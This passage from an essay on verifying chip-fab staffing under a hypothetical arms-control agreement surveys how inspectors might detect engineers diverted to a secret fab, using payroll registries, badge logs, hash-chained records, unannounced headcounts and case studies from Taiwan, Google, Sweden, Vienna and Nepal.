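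In principle, an employer and its staff could agree to report lower wages and share the tax they saved. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez explain in a theoretical paper why large firms seldom manage this. The firm keeps accurate records to run its business, and many employees know what is in them. Any one of them might go to the tax authority after a quarrel with a manager, out of conscience, or for a reward, and the chance that someone does rises with the number of employees who know.

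The risk of disclosure grows quickly with the number of people who know a secret. If, as a simplification, each person independently has a 1 percent chance per year of telling the authority, the chance that it stays secret for a year is 88 percent with 13 people, 22 percent with 150, and practically zero with 3,000.

The argument holds only if the authority acts on the reports it receives. If the host state is running the secret fab, an engineer who reports his own diversion to the tax office is informing the state that arranged it. Only a report that reaches the inspectorate would help, and he may face prison for making one. Suppose this lowers each person's yearly chance of exposing the secret from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. A secret shared by 150 people would then have an 86 percent chance of surviving one year and a 47 percent chance of surviving five. The 0.1 percent is a guess, but lowering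 the chance of exposure per person has a large effect, which is a good argument for giving staff a safe way to contact inspectors directly.

A diverted engineer would also lack the usual reason to report a false entry, because his contributions continue and he keeps his pension and sick pay.

Authorities can miss false entries for years even when they have good reason to check, as a Taiwanese case involving migrant labour shows. Taiwan caps a factory's migrant workers at 10 to 40 percent of its insured workforce, depending on the industry. According to the *調查報告* (investigation report) of the Control Yuan, the government's oversight body, a labour broker in Taichung set up 21 shell firms and used more than 200 local people to pad their insurance rolls. Officials took the headcount at the end of each month, so the broker enrolled people just before that date and removed them a few days later.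 Many were on several firms' rolls, listed at the lowest wage allowed for part-time staff.

The shell firms then brought in migrants as factory workers, and the broker sent them to building sites and other employers. The scheme ran for more than two years and earned the broker over NT$25 million before tip-offs exposed it. The Control Yuan found that the insurance bureau had regarded the pattern of short enrolments as normal, because factories often take on temporary staff when orders rise. City inspectors visited dormitories but did not check workplaces, and 71 of the 90 migrants named in the indictment had never had even a dormitory visit.

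A fab inspectorate could avoid the first mistake by asking for each person's full enrolment history instead of month-end totals. The insurance bureau suggested counting only people with contributions for the whole month. That would have made the padding much more expensive for the broker, though a state could easily afford it. The second mistake is more relevant to a secret fab, because officials could have discovered that the migrants were absent from their registered factories only by going there.

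### Chip engineers insured under another name

Taiwan's investigations of Chinese technology companies are a closer parallel because they concern chip engineers who work for one firm while another appears as their employer. Chinese companies need approval to operate in Taiwan, and the law bars them from some parts of the chip industry. Taiwanese investigators say many get around this by hiring through front companies. According to the Taipei Times (2025), investigators searched 34 locations and questioned 90 people in March 2025 about 11 firms, including SMIC, which they said had set up a Taiwanese branch posing as a company from Samoa. A sweep in July and August 2026 covered 17 companies and 64 locations (Reuters, *Taiwan investigates 17 Chinese firms for suspected poaching of high-tech talent*).

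These are allegations, and The Next Web's *Taiwan is investigating 17 Chinese firms for poaching its chip talent* notes that none of the 17 companies had been convicted. Courts have ruled on some of the older cases. *166 Investigations, 36 Convictions* (Edwards, 2026) summarises research by the news site Rest of World, which learned that investigators had completed 166 technology cases in six years. Rest of World found public court records for 36 of them, all of which ended in convictions for operating without approval. These records are a poor guide to the conviction rate, because Taiwanese cases enter the public record only after a judgment. In 33 of the 36 cases, the company was doing research or chip design, which a small team can do in a rented office, whereas a fab's production staff would be harder to hide.

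The Hsinchu District Court's *臺灣新竹地方法院刑事宣示判決筆錄* (2022), the record of a plea agreement, gives the most detailed account of how the paperwork worked. Starblaze, a Beijing company that designs controller chips for solid-state drives, opened an unapproved research centre near Hsinchu in 2018. Its engineers wanted salaries in local currency and needed labour and health insurance, which an unregistered company could not provide. So Starblaze signed a sham staffing contract with a Hong Kong human-resources firm that had an office in Taipei.

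On paper, the firm employed the engineers and dispatched them to Starblaze, but Starblaze chose whom to hire, and the engineers sent their work to Starblaze's servers and did not report to the firm. Between December 2018 and January 2021, Starblaze sent the firm about $990,000 for wages, insurance and taxes, and the firm kept 10 to 14 percent as a fee. The firm's personnel manager had clerks who knew nothing of the arrangement fill in the insurance forms, so Taiwan's labour and health insurance registries listed 13 people under the wrong employer.

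All 13 existed, received wages and had insurance, so an auditor who compared the human-resources firm's payroll with the registry would have found that they matched. To learn more, he would have had to visit the research centre or ask the engineers who gave them their tasks.

In the Hsinchu District Court's account, the first sign of trouble came in July 2020, when one of the engineers, unhappy that the company had docked his overtime, filed a complaint with prosecutors. The human-resources firm had to explain itself, and it responded by adding background checks for people Starblaze wanted to hire. Nine months later, investigators searched the offices and seized the contracts, recruitment files and a share-option plan for Starblaze employees. The false insurance forms became part of the case against the defendants, but the court does not say that the insurance agencies noticed anything.

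The complaint fits the theory of Kleven, Kreiner and Saez well. Few people knew the secret, but it was still at risk of exposure because one of them had a grievance and a prosecutor was willing to listen. A state could make such complaints from diverted engineers less likely by paying their overtime.

Other companies apparently avoided naming any employer. Investigators said that ACTT, a Chinese supplier of chip designs, told its Taiwanese staff to take out health insurance through trade unions or district offices (Taipei Times, 2024). In Taiwan, an occupational union can insure people who are self-employed or have no fixed employer, so their entries name the union. UDN's *設點滲透 胡潤知名陸企 違法在台挖角*, a news report on a March 2026 sweep, describes the same method at a lithography-equipment maker from Hefei. The company had no Taiwanese entity, and managers helped employees join a union so they could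 build up their insurance records.

In these cases the insurance arrangements helped to conceal the employer, and the public accounts don't describe them as the lead that started an investigation, though investigators may have used insurance data without announcing it. The companies' efforts to conceal themselves suggest that they saw ordinary enrolment as a risk. But they couldn't leave their staff uninsured, because skilled engineers expect a pension and health cover.

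Fronts have appeared in repeated sweeps, which suggests that neither the registry nor the raids deter every company. In August 2026 investigators listed sham dispatch through human-resources consultancies as one of three common methods, according to UDN's *調查局偵辦17家中企 國科微列美軍事貿易黑名單涉來台挖角*. One company in that sweep, a Shenzhen display-chip designer, had already come under investigation in 2025 and had allegedly set up again. UDN also reported that a company in the March sweep had run an unapproved trading business for 16 years. Taiwan's authorities were looking for these companies and controlled the registry. An international inspectorate would have to find similar arrangements with less access, and perhaps against the wishes of the authorities who keep the records.

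Inspectors could make better use of the registry by following people who leave declared plants. About 230 direct employees leave the example plant each year. Most would reappear in the registry under another chip company, a university or some other recognisable employer, or start drawing a pension. Inspectors could pick out experienced process engineers who next appear under a staffing agency, an occupational union or a company founded a few months earlier. Some would be consultants or have joined a genuine start-up, so the entry would only be a reason to ask for an interview. It would be a much stronger reason if several engineers from the same department appeared under the same small agency. The search would miss diverted engineers who were still registered at the plant, and a state that expected such a search could keep all of them registered there.

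Interviews can also mislead inspectors, because an employee of a front company may not know who he works for. Edwards describes a chip designer in Hsinchu who took a job in 2020 with what he believed was an American company. He began to doubt this when he realised that he had never spoken to an American colleague and that everyone in his weekly meetings was in Nanjing. If inspectors had asked him before then to name his employer, he would have given the wrong answer in good faith. They would have learned more by asking who attended his meetings and where he sent his designs.

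## Badge logs and other records of attendance

Badge logs, the electronic records of entries and exits at a site's gates and doors, are the first records in the audit that give direct evidence of where an engineer was. His wage and insurance records can be in perfect order even if he has not entered the plant for a year. A fab has more locked doors than most workplaces because it has to protect trade secrets and keep out dust, so one person can generate many log entries in a single shift. The logs' value to inspectors depends mostly on who runs the badge system. A plant that runs its own and wants to deceive inspectors can add a missing engineer to the log as easily as to the payroll.

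### From the gate to the machine

Plants differ in the details, but a technician arriving for a shift typically scans his card at the outer gate and again at the door of the building. In the gowning room he puts on a hood, coverall, gloves and boots. He then enters the cleanroom, usually through another card-controlled door, and logs in at the machine he will run or repair.

| Point | What the system records | How the entry can mislead |
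|---|---|---|
| Outer gate | Card number, time and direction | Someone else carried the card |
| Building door | Card number and time | Two people entered on one card, or nobody recorded the exit |
| Gowning room | At some plants, the number of the garment and its wearer | Someone collected a garment for a colleague |
| Cleanroom door | Card number and time | Someone else carried the card |
| Tool log-in | User account, machine and action | A colleague used the account, or the user logged in from elsewhere |

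A door reader detects the chip in a card, and a database links that card to a name. Anyone who reads the log has to assume that the named person was holding the card. Requiring a typed code as well helps little, since an engineer who lends his card can also share the code. A fingerprint or face reader is much better, provided that the plant enrolled the right person. If it enrolled a stand-in under the engineer's name, the reader would accept the stand-in as the engineer.

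The tool log-in is the most informative of the five because it ties a person to a piece of work, but it covers some of the most important people poorly. Many senior process engineers spend most of the day at a desk, where they study the machines' data, so they may pass only the gate and the building door. The payroll tests also cover them poorly.

### The badge of Linwei Ding

The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, shows how easily a badge can be used without its owner present. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), Google required employees to use a badge at front entrances and had cameras at most entry points. It also stored badge times and network log-ins in one database, and its software was meant to raise an alert when an employee's badge and log-in were used in different places.

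In late November 2023 Ding was in Beijing, presenting his start-up to investors without Google's knowledge. On 4, 6 and 8 December another employee scanned Ding's badge at his office building in the United States, according to the indictment quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*. The log therefore showed Ding at work on those three days while he was in China. On 8 December he told a Google investigator, who had asked about files he had uploaded, that he did not intend to leave the company.

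Google learned of the Beijing presentation around 29 December. Its investigators then checked footage from the entrance and saw the colleague with the badge. The colleague told them that Ding had asked for the scans to make it look as if he was working from his office. Prosecutors said at the trial that the colleague was one of Ding's former interns, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*.

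In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to just under a year in prison (Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). The jury did not rule on the badge allegation because no count concerned it, but the footage and the colleague's admission are strong evidence for it.

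The video exposed the false entries only because somebody had a reason to watch it about three weeks after the scans. If Google had overwritten its footage after two weeks, that evidence would have been gone. The indictment also doesn't say that the automatic alert found the scans, although the system seems designed to catch this kind of mismatch. A fab inspectorate should therefore set a minimum period for keeping footage and check a random sample of badge entries against it, without waiting for a tip.

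Google, however, was the victim and wanted to know the truth. A plant that had diverted its own engineers would control both the badge log and the cameras, and could enter false records directly into the database without needing an intern.

### Signs of an invented log

Real logs contain mistakes. Byggföretagen's *Arbetsplatskontroller* (2026), a survey by the Swedish construction employers' federation, scored how well people logged in and out at building sites run by its larger members. A day with an entry but no exit scored 50, and a complete day scored 100. The average was 84, and people forgot to log out more often than they forgot to log in. If every fault was a missing exit, about a third of entries had no matching exit. But Byggföretagen also describes the 84 as the percentage of people who log in and out correctly, which would make faults half as common.

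A fab should record exits more completely than a building site, because a turnstile can refuse to let people out until they present a card. Inspectors would learn most by comparing a plant's share of missing exits with its own past share. Suppose that 3 percent of entries lacked an exit before the agreement. If a particular group of engineers had no missing exits afterwards, someone might be fabricating their records. A careless forger would instead leave out exits, so that an engineer who entered on Monday still appeared to be in the building on Thursday.

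Cards that always move together suggest that one person is carrying several. If the 450 members of a crew at the example plant arrive at random over half an hour, about 1,100 pairs will pass the gate within ten seconds of each other on a single day. But a crew works only about 15 shifts a month, and the same pair would hardly ever arrive together by chance on five of them. Couples, friends and people who share a car will regularly arrive together, so inspectors would have to look at the footage or meet the people before drawing any conclusion.

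Invented attendance records also tend to be too regular. Real employees oversleep, catch flu and leave their cards at home. When snow delays the buses, half a crew arrives late on the same morning, a pattern that randomly generated arrival times won't show unless someone adds it. One engineer with no late arrivals, sick days or replacement cards in a year may be healthy and punctual, but ten in the same department would be harder to explain.

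Inspectors can then compare the log with what people use or do inside. Suppose the log shows 1,000 people entering the cleanroom each day, and the plant issues one clean garment to each person who enters. If 100 of the entries are false, the laundry will receive only 900 garments. If 15 are false, the shortfall is 1.5 percent, which visitors or torn garments could easily hide. Meal totals have the same weakness, and they also miss the many people who bring their own lunch.

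These comparisons become much stronger when the records identify individuals. If the plant numbers its garments, inspectors can ask which one a certain engineer wore on a certain day. If the canteen takes payment by card, they can look for someone who bought lunch most days last year and has bought none since March, although the log still records his badge at the entrance every morning.

Tool log-ins are harder to fake. When an engineer changes a setting on an etching machine, the change should also appear in the machine's data and in measurements of the wafers. A colleague could cover for a diverted engineer by doing the work under his account, but that would add one more person who might tell the inspectorate.

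The plant normally controls the gate and door logs, garment records, production software and cameras. An outside laundry, caterer or bus company may keep invoices that would help expose a dishonest plant manager, but a host state could still pressure domestic firms to change their records. The best source of independent records is probably a foreign equipment maker, whose service reports may name the plant engineers who worked alongside its staff.

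### Logs that resist changes, and gates that inspectors run

A plant that hands over its log once a year has a year to edit it. One inexpensive remedy is to make later changes detectable. Sweden requires this even of restaurants that record their staff on paper. According to the Swedish Tax Agency (2026), the book must be bound, with numbered pages and entries in indelible ink, and staff must make each entry immediately at the start or end of a shift. Adding a page or erasing a name would therefore leave a trace.

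An electronic log can get similar protection from a hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a longer text. Changing one digit of the text produces a completely different hash, and with a good method nobody knows a practical way to find another text with the same one. Each time someone badges in or out, the system computes:

new hash = H(previous hash, new entry)

Here H is the public method of computing the hash. Because each hash depends on the one before, it depends on every earlier entry. Every hour the plant sends the inspectorate its latest hash, which reveals nobody's name. If the plant later inserts a visit on 3 March, all the hashes from that point on will change. At the audit, inspectors take the full log, recompute the hashes and compare them with those they already hold. Honest plants will need to correct errors, which they can do by adding an entry that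 explains the old one.

The method can't detect an entry that was false from the start. A plant could have its software record 15 absent engineers as arriving at about eight every morning. But it would have to do this before knowing when inspectors were coming, and inspectors making an unannounced count could ask to see anyone the log showed entering minutes earlier.

The more ambitious option is for the inspectorate to install its own turnstiles. Each would admit one person at a time and have a camera and a reader that compares the person's face with their photograph on the declared staff list. The electronics would sit in a sealed cabinet and store the data under the inspectorate's control, and the plant would get a copy. The seal wouldn't stop anyone from opening the cabinet, but if inspectors found it broken, they would have reason to distrust the data recorded since their last visit.

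| Arrangement | What it guards against | What a plant could still do |
|---|---|---|
| The plant hands over its log at each audit | Careless errors | Rewrite any entry before the audit |
| The plant sends hashes every hour | Later rewriting | Enter false attendance on the day |
| The inspectorate runs sealed gates | False entries in the plant's software | Use stand-ins who enrolled under other names, or unmonitored exits |

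The inspectorate would need to enrol everyone in person, check an identity document and ask some questions about the job, or a stand-in could have a valid pass from the first day. It would also need to monitor every entrance and exit. Otherwise an engineer could enter through the monitored gate, leave soon after by the loading dock and still be recorded as present. Fire exits have to remain usable, so they would need alarms and cameras. A power cut would leave a gap in the record, and a state could cause one deliberately, so every long gap should lead to an extra visit.

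Queues need not be a serious obstacle, since six lanes that each admitted ten people a minute would let in a crew of 450 in seven and a half minutes. The bigger problem is political, because a foreign body would be recording the faces of thousands of people every day. An agreement might therefore begin with hourly hashes and reserve inspector-run gates for plants whose numbers had repeatedly been inconsistent.

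### Attendance registers on building sites

The closest working systems are on building sites in Belgium and Sweden. Contractors there must register who is present, and inspectors can arrive unannounced and compare the register with the people they find.

Belgium introduced its system, Checkin@Work, in 2014. It covers building projects worth at least €500,000, according to the European Platform Undeclared Work's *Declaration of Works and Checkin@Work* (2023). Each entry identifies the worker, the employer, the site and the time. The social security office runs the database, so contractors cannot keep a private version to show inspectors. *Posting workers to Belgium* (2024), a guide by the law firm ALTIUS, adds that everyone must be registered before starting work, including agency workers and the self-employed.

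This central database would suit a fab inspectorate, but its entries are weaker evidence than a badge event at a guarded gate because someone can make them on a laptop or smartphone and enter a false name as easily as a true one. The official guidance, Working in Belgium's *Check In and Out at Work*, also gives employers 30 days to report mistakes. A fab inspectorate that allowed corrections should keep the original entries as well, because a plant could otherwise alter its log after a surprise visit.

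Officials at the social security office thought the Belgian databases helped them choose sites to inspect, but as of 2023 nobody had evaluated the databases.

Sweden has better evidence. It has required staff registers in restaurants and hairdressers' salons since 2007 and electronic ones on building sites since 2016. Tax inspectors may ask people on site for proof of identity and check their names against the register. If parliament approves a government bill from June 2026, registers will also have to name the legal employer of anyone employed by another firm, and electronic registers will have to be able to send their data to the tax agency. That would help inspectors account for dispatched workers.

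In *Hur påverkas restaurang- och byggbranschen av personalliggare?*, the tax agency's own analysts estimated the effects of the registers (Angelov, Bolin and Wallberg 2019). Restaurants declared more employees after the reform, probably because some undeclared jobs became official. The registers had no measurable effect on the construction industry as a whole. But when inspectors visited a building firm or restaurant, it reported higher wages that month and for a short time afterwards, though at smaller firms the increase lasted.

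The analysts looked only at firms with a single visit and controlled for general trends and lasting differences between firms. Reported wages are an indirect measure, since a firm can declare more pay without keeping a truthful register. Still, the results suggest visits to construction firms had more effect than the duty to keep a register alone, which is a good reason not to rely on a fab's log without visiting the site.

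The Swedish tax agency, Skatteverket, reported faults at just under 30 percent of firms on Stockholm building sites in 2023 and just under 20 percent in 2025. The later checks concentrated on larger sites, which more often have a register, so practice may have improved less than the figures suggest. Byggföretagen's consultants checked 3,436 people in 136 unannounced visits to sites run by companies that had volunteered for the survey. About 190 people, or 5.6 percent, could not produce a correct identity document. An inspectorate that treated every missing document at a fab as a sign of a stand-in would therefore make many false accusations.

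The building-site systems are designed to catch people who are working but not in the register. Regeringen's *Effektivare kontrollmöjligheter i systemen för rot, rut, grön teknik och personalliggare* (2026), the Swedish government's bill, sets out a fixed fee of 12,500 kronor for firms, plus 2,500 kronor for each such worker. The charge per person does not apply to someone who is in the register but absent from the site. A fab inspectorate would mostly be looking for such absentees, so it would have to start from the names in the log and look for each person on site.

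## Counting people on site

In a headcount, inspectors count the people on site. In a stronger version, they also check each person's identity against the declared staff list. A host state can falsify a payroll, a registry entry or a badge log from an office, but to pass a headcount with identity checks it has to produce an actual person for every name on the list. If inspectors also test what people know, each person has to be able to do the job.

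### How an unannounced count would run

International inspectors can rarely arrive without warning, since they usually have to cross a border. Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens the IAEA's access to nuclear sites, a state normally gets 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours at a site where inspectors are already working. In two hours, a state could drive diverted engineers back from a secret fab perhaps 150 kilometres away, but in 24 hours it could fly them in from anywhere in the country. An inspectorate would therefore do best to keep staff permanently near the declared plants and to visit often for routine reasons, so that the inspectors' arrival would not reveal that a count was about to start.

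On arrival, inspectors post someone at every exit. They can't lock people in, but they check the identification of everyone who enters or leaves. They also copy the badge log and the day's roster immediately, before anyone can alter either to match the headcount.

Inspectors then divide the plant into zones with few doors between them, such as the cleanroom, the floor of pumps and gas lines beneath it, the offices, the canteen and the warehouse. Separate teams count all the zones at the same time. If one team counted them in turn, workers could move ahead of it and be counted twice. Identity checks also guard against double counting, because anyone counted twice would need a second name and photograph.

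Each team compares faces and cards with the photographs on the declared staff list and notes the name, place and time. About 1,485 people are likely to be at the example plant on a weekday. Checking them at a minute each would take just under 25 inspector-hours, or about two hours for a team of twelve. Some honest staff will have no document with them. On the Swedish building sites, 5.6 percent of people could not produce a correct one. At that rate, inspectors would have to identify about 83 people at the plant in some other way. They will also find people not on the list, and should ask who employs them and since when.

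The most important work after the count is following up on people who should have been on shift and weren't. The plant should explain every absence the same day, before it knows which ones inspectors will check. Most of the explanations will be holidays, illness, training courses or business trips. Leave forms come from the plant, and doctors' certificates from people whom the host state can pressure, so neither is strong evidence. Seeing the absent person is better evidence, although by then the state will have had time to bring him back.

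Even a late meeting has some value, because a secret fab would be hard to run if its lithography engineers might have to return to their old plant at a few days' notice. Inspectors should also keep the names of absentees and look for them first at the next count. Someone who was on holiday will probably be back by then, while a diverted engineer will be missing again unless the state knows when to recall him.

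### Counting people in a cleanroom

A cleanroom suit hides nearly everything an inspector would use to recognise someone. The hood and mask leave only a strip around the eyes visible, and goggles may cover that as well. Staff can't take the hood off inside, because skin and hair shed particles.

Inspectors can avoid this problem by identifying people in the gowning room, where everyone has a bare face. Staff leave the cleanroom to eat and use the toilet, so all of them will pass through during a twelve-hour shift. Two inspectors in suits would still have to go inside at the start and count the people there. If they counted 160 people and only 150 of those came out, either the inspectors miscounted or ten people left by another door. Someone would therefore also have to watch the emergency exits and the large doors for moving machines.

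The team that enters the cleanroom should be small and trained, because an inspector who moves abruptly or leans on a machine can spread particles. Ordinary paper sheds fibres, so the team would need cleanroom paper or a wiped-down tablet. If a batch of wafers failed that week, the plant's operator might blame the visit and demand compensation. Readings from the cleanroom's particle counters before, during and after the visit would help show whether the inspectors were responsible.

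Trade secrets are another reason to do most of the counting outside the cleanroom. Someone who walks through a cleanroom can see which machines the plant has bought, how many of each, and how it has arranged them, all of which a competitor would like to know. An inspector in the gowning room can count staff without seeing the machines. For the short visit inside, the agreement would need managed-access rules, which limit what inspectors can see.

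Many senior engineers work at desks outside the cleanroom, and in a highly automated fab their control room may be in another building or another city. A team has to count the people there at the same time as the count at the fab. Engineers who work from home are harder to verify. A video call shows that an engineer is alive and knows the job, but the engineer could be calling from a secret fab.

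### Telling an engineer from a stand-in

An identity check would not reveal that a state had diverted thirty process engineers and replaced them with thirty graduates, because each graduate would have a genuine card in their own name and would be at their desk when inspectors visited.

A short private interview could detect many such substitutions if the interviewer has worked in a fab. Inspectors could pick a recent event from a machine's records, such as an alarm or a failed batch, and ask the engineer responsible what he did about it. A good graduate who can explain how plasma etching works would find it much harder to explain why a particular etching machine stopped last Tuesday, what the team suspected first, and whom he called. Inspectors could then question a colleague separately about the same event.

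Inspectors could also ask an engineer, at his own desk, to show the last change he made to a process and explain why he made it, without disclosing the settings. Questions drawn from the plant's recent records are harder to rehearse than a fixed list, which would become known after the first visit.

Some real engineers will do badly in interviews, as they may be nervous, highly specialised, or unlucky in their interpreter. Before treating interviews as evidence, the inspectorate should test them at a cooperative plant on a mix of known engineers and recent graduates, and record how often interviewers misjudge each group. It needs those error rates to decide how much a failed interview means. Forty interviews of fifteen minutes each take ten hours, so inspectors would have to concentrate on jobs for which qualified people are scarce.

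A state with enough experienced engineers to use as stand-ins could send them to the secret fab instead, and would not need to divert anyone from the declared plant. Part-time diversion is a better way to get around the interview. An engineer who works three days a week at the declared plant and two at a secret one will know about last Tuesday's alarm, and will be there to explain it on most visits.

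### Covering all the shifts

If a tenth of the people due at work at the example plant are on leave, ill or travelling, inspectors should find the following numbers.

| When inspectors count | Who is due at work | People due | People found | Share of the staff list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday, daytime | Day staff and one crew | 1,650 | 1,485 | 49.5% |
| Any night | One crew | 450 | 405 | 13.5% |
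| Weekend, daytime | One crew | 450 | 405 | 13.5% |
| Enough counts to cover everyone | Day staff and all four crews | 3,000 | 2,700 | 90% |

Even a well-timed single count covers at most half the list. The other crews are off shift, and inspectors can't distinguish a technician who is asleep at home after a night shift from one who is working at a secret fab. To check the whole list, they have to count all four crews.

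Inspectors should count all the crews within a few days. If they counted one crew in March and another in June, the plant could say that a missing technician had changed crews in between, and this might be true. A short window also means the plant would need more stand-ins, because inspectors would recognise anyone who appeared on two crews.

The shortest possible counting window depends on the roster. Suppose a plant has four crews. Two work four days in a row, one by day and one by night, while the other two are off, and then the pairs swap. If the first pair finishes on a Thursday, inspectors can count the day staff and the first crew that afternoon, the second crew that evening, the third crew on Friday afternoon and the fourth on Friday evening. The whole count takes about 30 hours.

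The plant knows its roster, however, and would soon learn to expect inspectors on the last day of a block. If they arrived at the start of one, they would need almost five days to see everybody. In either case, only the first count is a surprise. By Friday evening the plant has had more than a day's notice, so a technician on the fourth crew has had time to return from almost anywhere. Inspectors should vary which crew they count first and give that count the most weight.

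Counting staff at several declared plants at once would stop a state from moving the same engineers between them. At twelve inspectors per plant, ten plants would need 120, which is a large team to assemble discreetly.

Inspectors would learn more from the names of the people they didn't find than from the total headcount. If 15 staff had gone to a secret fab, the headcount would fall by only 13 or 14 out of 2,700.

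### Surprise visits to schools and clinics

Development economists have done more unannounced attendance checks than arms inspectors have. In the best-known study, Chaudhury, Hammer and colleagues (2006) sent survey teams to primary schools and health clinics in Bangladesh, Ecuador, India, Indonesia, Peru and Uganda. They chose the facilities at random and arrived without notice, because official attendance records were unreliable. The teams obtained the names of the staff and then looked for each person. *Showing Up is the First Step*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, puts the number of surprise visits at almost 70,000.

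On average, 19 percent of teachers and 35 percent of health workers were absent. In India, a quarter of the teachers at government primary schools were absent, and only about half were teaching when visitors arrived. A headcount of the people in the building would therefore have overstated how many were doing their jobs.

Chaudhury and colleagues found that absence was spread across many workers rather than mostly due to a few ghost workers. Senior staff such as head teachers and doctors were absent more often than junior staff, and absence was lower where buildings and facilities were better. Punishment was very rare. Of nearly 3,000 head teachers at Indian government schools, only one reported a dismissal for repeated absence.

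Later research suggests that the problem has persisted. Muralidharan, Das and colleagues (2017) compared schools in the same Indian villages and found that teacher absence fell only from about 26 percent in 2003 to about 24 percent in 2010, despite heavy spending on schools. Absence fell more where inspections had become more frequent, but this is a correlation, and those villages may have improved in other ways too.

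A fab should have much lower absence than a village school, because a missing technician stops work that supervisors are watching. The 19 percent therefore doesn't indicate how many of a fab's staff will be away on an ordinary day. The 10 percent in the example is an assumption, and inspectors would have to measure the real rate at each plant. The survey teams' method of arriving unannounced with a list of names would work well for this. The finding about senior staff may also apply to fabs, since experienced process engineers will often have a good reason to be away, such as visiting a supplier or attending a conference.

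An employer can defeat an attendance check by excusing absences, as happened in an experiment with nurses in Rajasthan, India (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster 2008). The nurses had to time-stamp a register on certain days and lost pay if they were absent too often. Attendance rose sharply at first, but the local health administration then let nurses claim more and more "exempt days", and after 16 months the scheme no longer had any effect. The nurses didn't need to forge records because their absences were authorized. A chip plant could likewise excuse the absence of diverted engineers by assigning them to long training courses. Inspectors should therefore include excused absences in their counts and ask any department with many of them to explain why.

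### The troop counts in Vienna

From 1973 to 1989, NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, negotiated in Vienna over cuts to their forces in Central Europe. They never reached an agreement, largely because they disagreed about how many soldiers were already there.

Brady (1981), in *Negotiating European Security*, describes the dispute. The West opened in 1973 with an estimate of 925,000 Warsaw Pact ground troops in the zone. The East gave no figures until 1976, when it declared 805,000. The Western estimate for the same date was more than 150,000 higher, and an exchange of new data in 1980 left a gap of about the same size. Both sides had by then accepted a ceiling of roughly 700,000 in principle. To reach it, the East would have had to withdraw 105,000 soldiers by its own count and more than 260,000 by the Western count.

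Brady suggests that the two sides may have been counting different people. The West included everyone in army uniform, while the East included those who did work that ground forces normally do, so a man in uniform with some other job could be only in the West's total. Unless a host state and the inspectorate agree before the first count on who belongs on the staff list, a similar difference in definitions could lead each to accuse the other of bad faith.

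At least some of the gap may have been deliberate. The CIA's *Miscellaneous* (1980) is a translation of a secret Polish report on a visit to the Soviet General Staff that March. Soviet officers presented the figures that the Soviet Union and Poland would submit in Vienna and proposed that Poland declare a new category of 13,000 men, perhaps the staff and trainees of its aviation schools. They insisted that nobody should be able to infer that "numbers, thus far concealed" were coming to light. The wording suggests concealment, although the report says that both sides already knew this category had been outside the talks. A state can leave people out of its count by choosing a convenient definition, without inventing a false number, and an outsider will find it hard to prove the intent.

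Bluth, who worked from Eastern archives that opened later, writes that the Warsaw Pact wanted to preserve its advantages while constraining West German forces. That would have given the Pact a reason to keep its declared total low.

The Western figures were also uncertain. In July 1973, three months before the talks opened, the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet troops in the zone by 18 percent, from 390,000 to about 460,000, and thought the true number might be higher. According to *MBFR, September 1973–January 1977*, a collection of American diplomatic records, two officials complained to Henry Kissinger, then the president's national security adviser, that their data was "turning to jelly". One of them, Helmut Sonnenfeldt, said in August that the margin of error for inspection might be larger than a proposed 5 percent cut. At the example plant, 5 percent is 150 people, which is the number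 of experienced staff in the secret fab imagined earlier.

Inspections could have narrowed the gap, but the two sides didn't agree on any. In December 1979 the West proposed inspections and observers at declared entry and exit points, and asked for figures for each division. Brady recounts that the East had long dismissed inspection as an excuse for spying, and that it accused the West of using the dispute to learn how Eastern forces were organised. A state might make the same complaint about a staff list that names every lithography engineer and their department.

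By 1988 the Soviet position had changed. The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting* records a warning from the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, to his allies before they published their troop numbers. He said the West already knew the figures to within about 10,000 men and would notice if they were too low. If they were too high, someone would check them "on the spot" and expose the deception. The minutes are good evidence that the prospect of inspection can discourage a false declaration before anyone counts. But a fab inspectorate would be looking for a much smaller discrepancy, perhaps 15 people rather than the 10,000 that worried Yazov.

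The Warsaw Pact published its data on 30 January 1989. American officials called the numbers "in the right ballpark", according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks*, though they still differed significantly from NATO's. A senior European diplomat said in the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* that NATO had become less interested in a statistical baseline and more interested in limits and ways to verify them. The 1990 treaty that came out of the successor talks set binding limits on tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Limits on troop numbers came two years later in a separate political agreement. Negotiators had good practical reasons for starting with equipment, since tanks have serial numbers and soldiers can change uniform, go on leave, or move to a unit that the agreement doesn't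 cover.

### Counting fighters in Nepal

International staff in Nepal interviewed the people on a declared list one by one, which nobody had managed to do in Vienna. After a peace agreement ended the civil war in November 2006, the Maoist army moved into seven main camps and their satellite camps. The United Nations Mission in Nepal (UNMIN) had to find out who in the camps qualified as a combatant.

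In the first stage, the mission registered everyone present. By February 2007 it had registered more than 30,850 people and 3,420 weapons, according to UN News' *Nepal* (2007), and its head, Ian Martin, had expressed "grave concern" that some Maoists had already left the camps. Peace Accords Matrix's *Verification/Monitoring Mechanism*, part of a research project on peace agreements, gives 31,252 people and 3,475 weapons in March, or about nine people for every weapon. This ratio might mean that many of those present had never been fighters, or that the Maoists had kept weapons back. It couldn't show who qualified as a combatant, because the parties had agreed that combatants didn't need to have weapons.

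The second stage tested eligibility. A combatant had to have joined before 25 May 2006 and been at least 18 on that date. According to a mission statement quoted in *UN Nepal mission rejects criticism over Maoist verification*, each person had to show a Maoist army identity card and answer detailed questions in a confidential interview. Interviewers sent doubtful cases to a higher level for review. The results are available from RAOnline, a website that reposted the mission's figures, and Peace Accords Matrix.

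| Result | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verified as members of the Maoist army | 19,602 | 61% |
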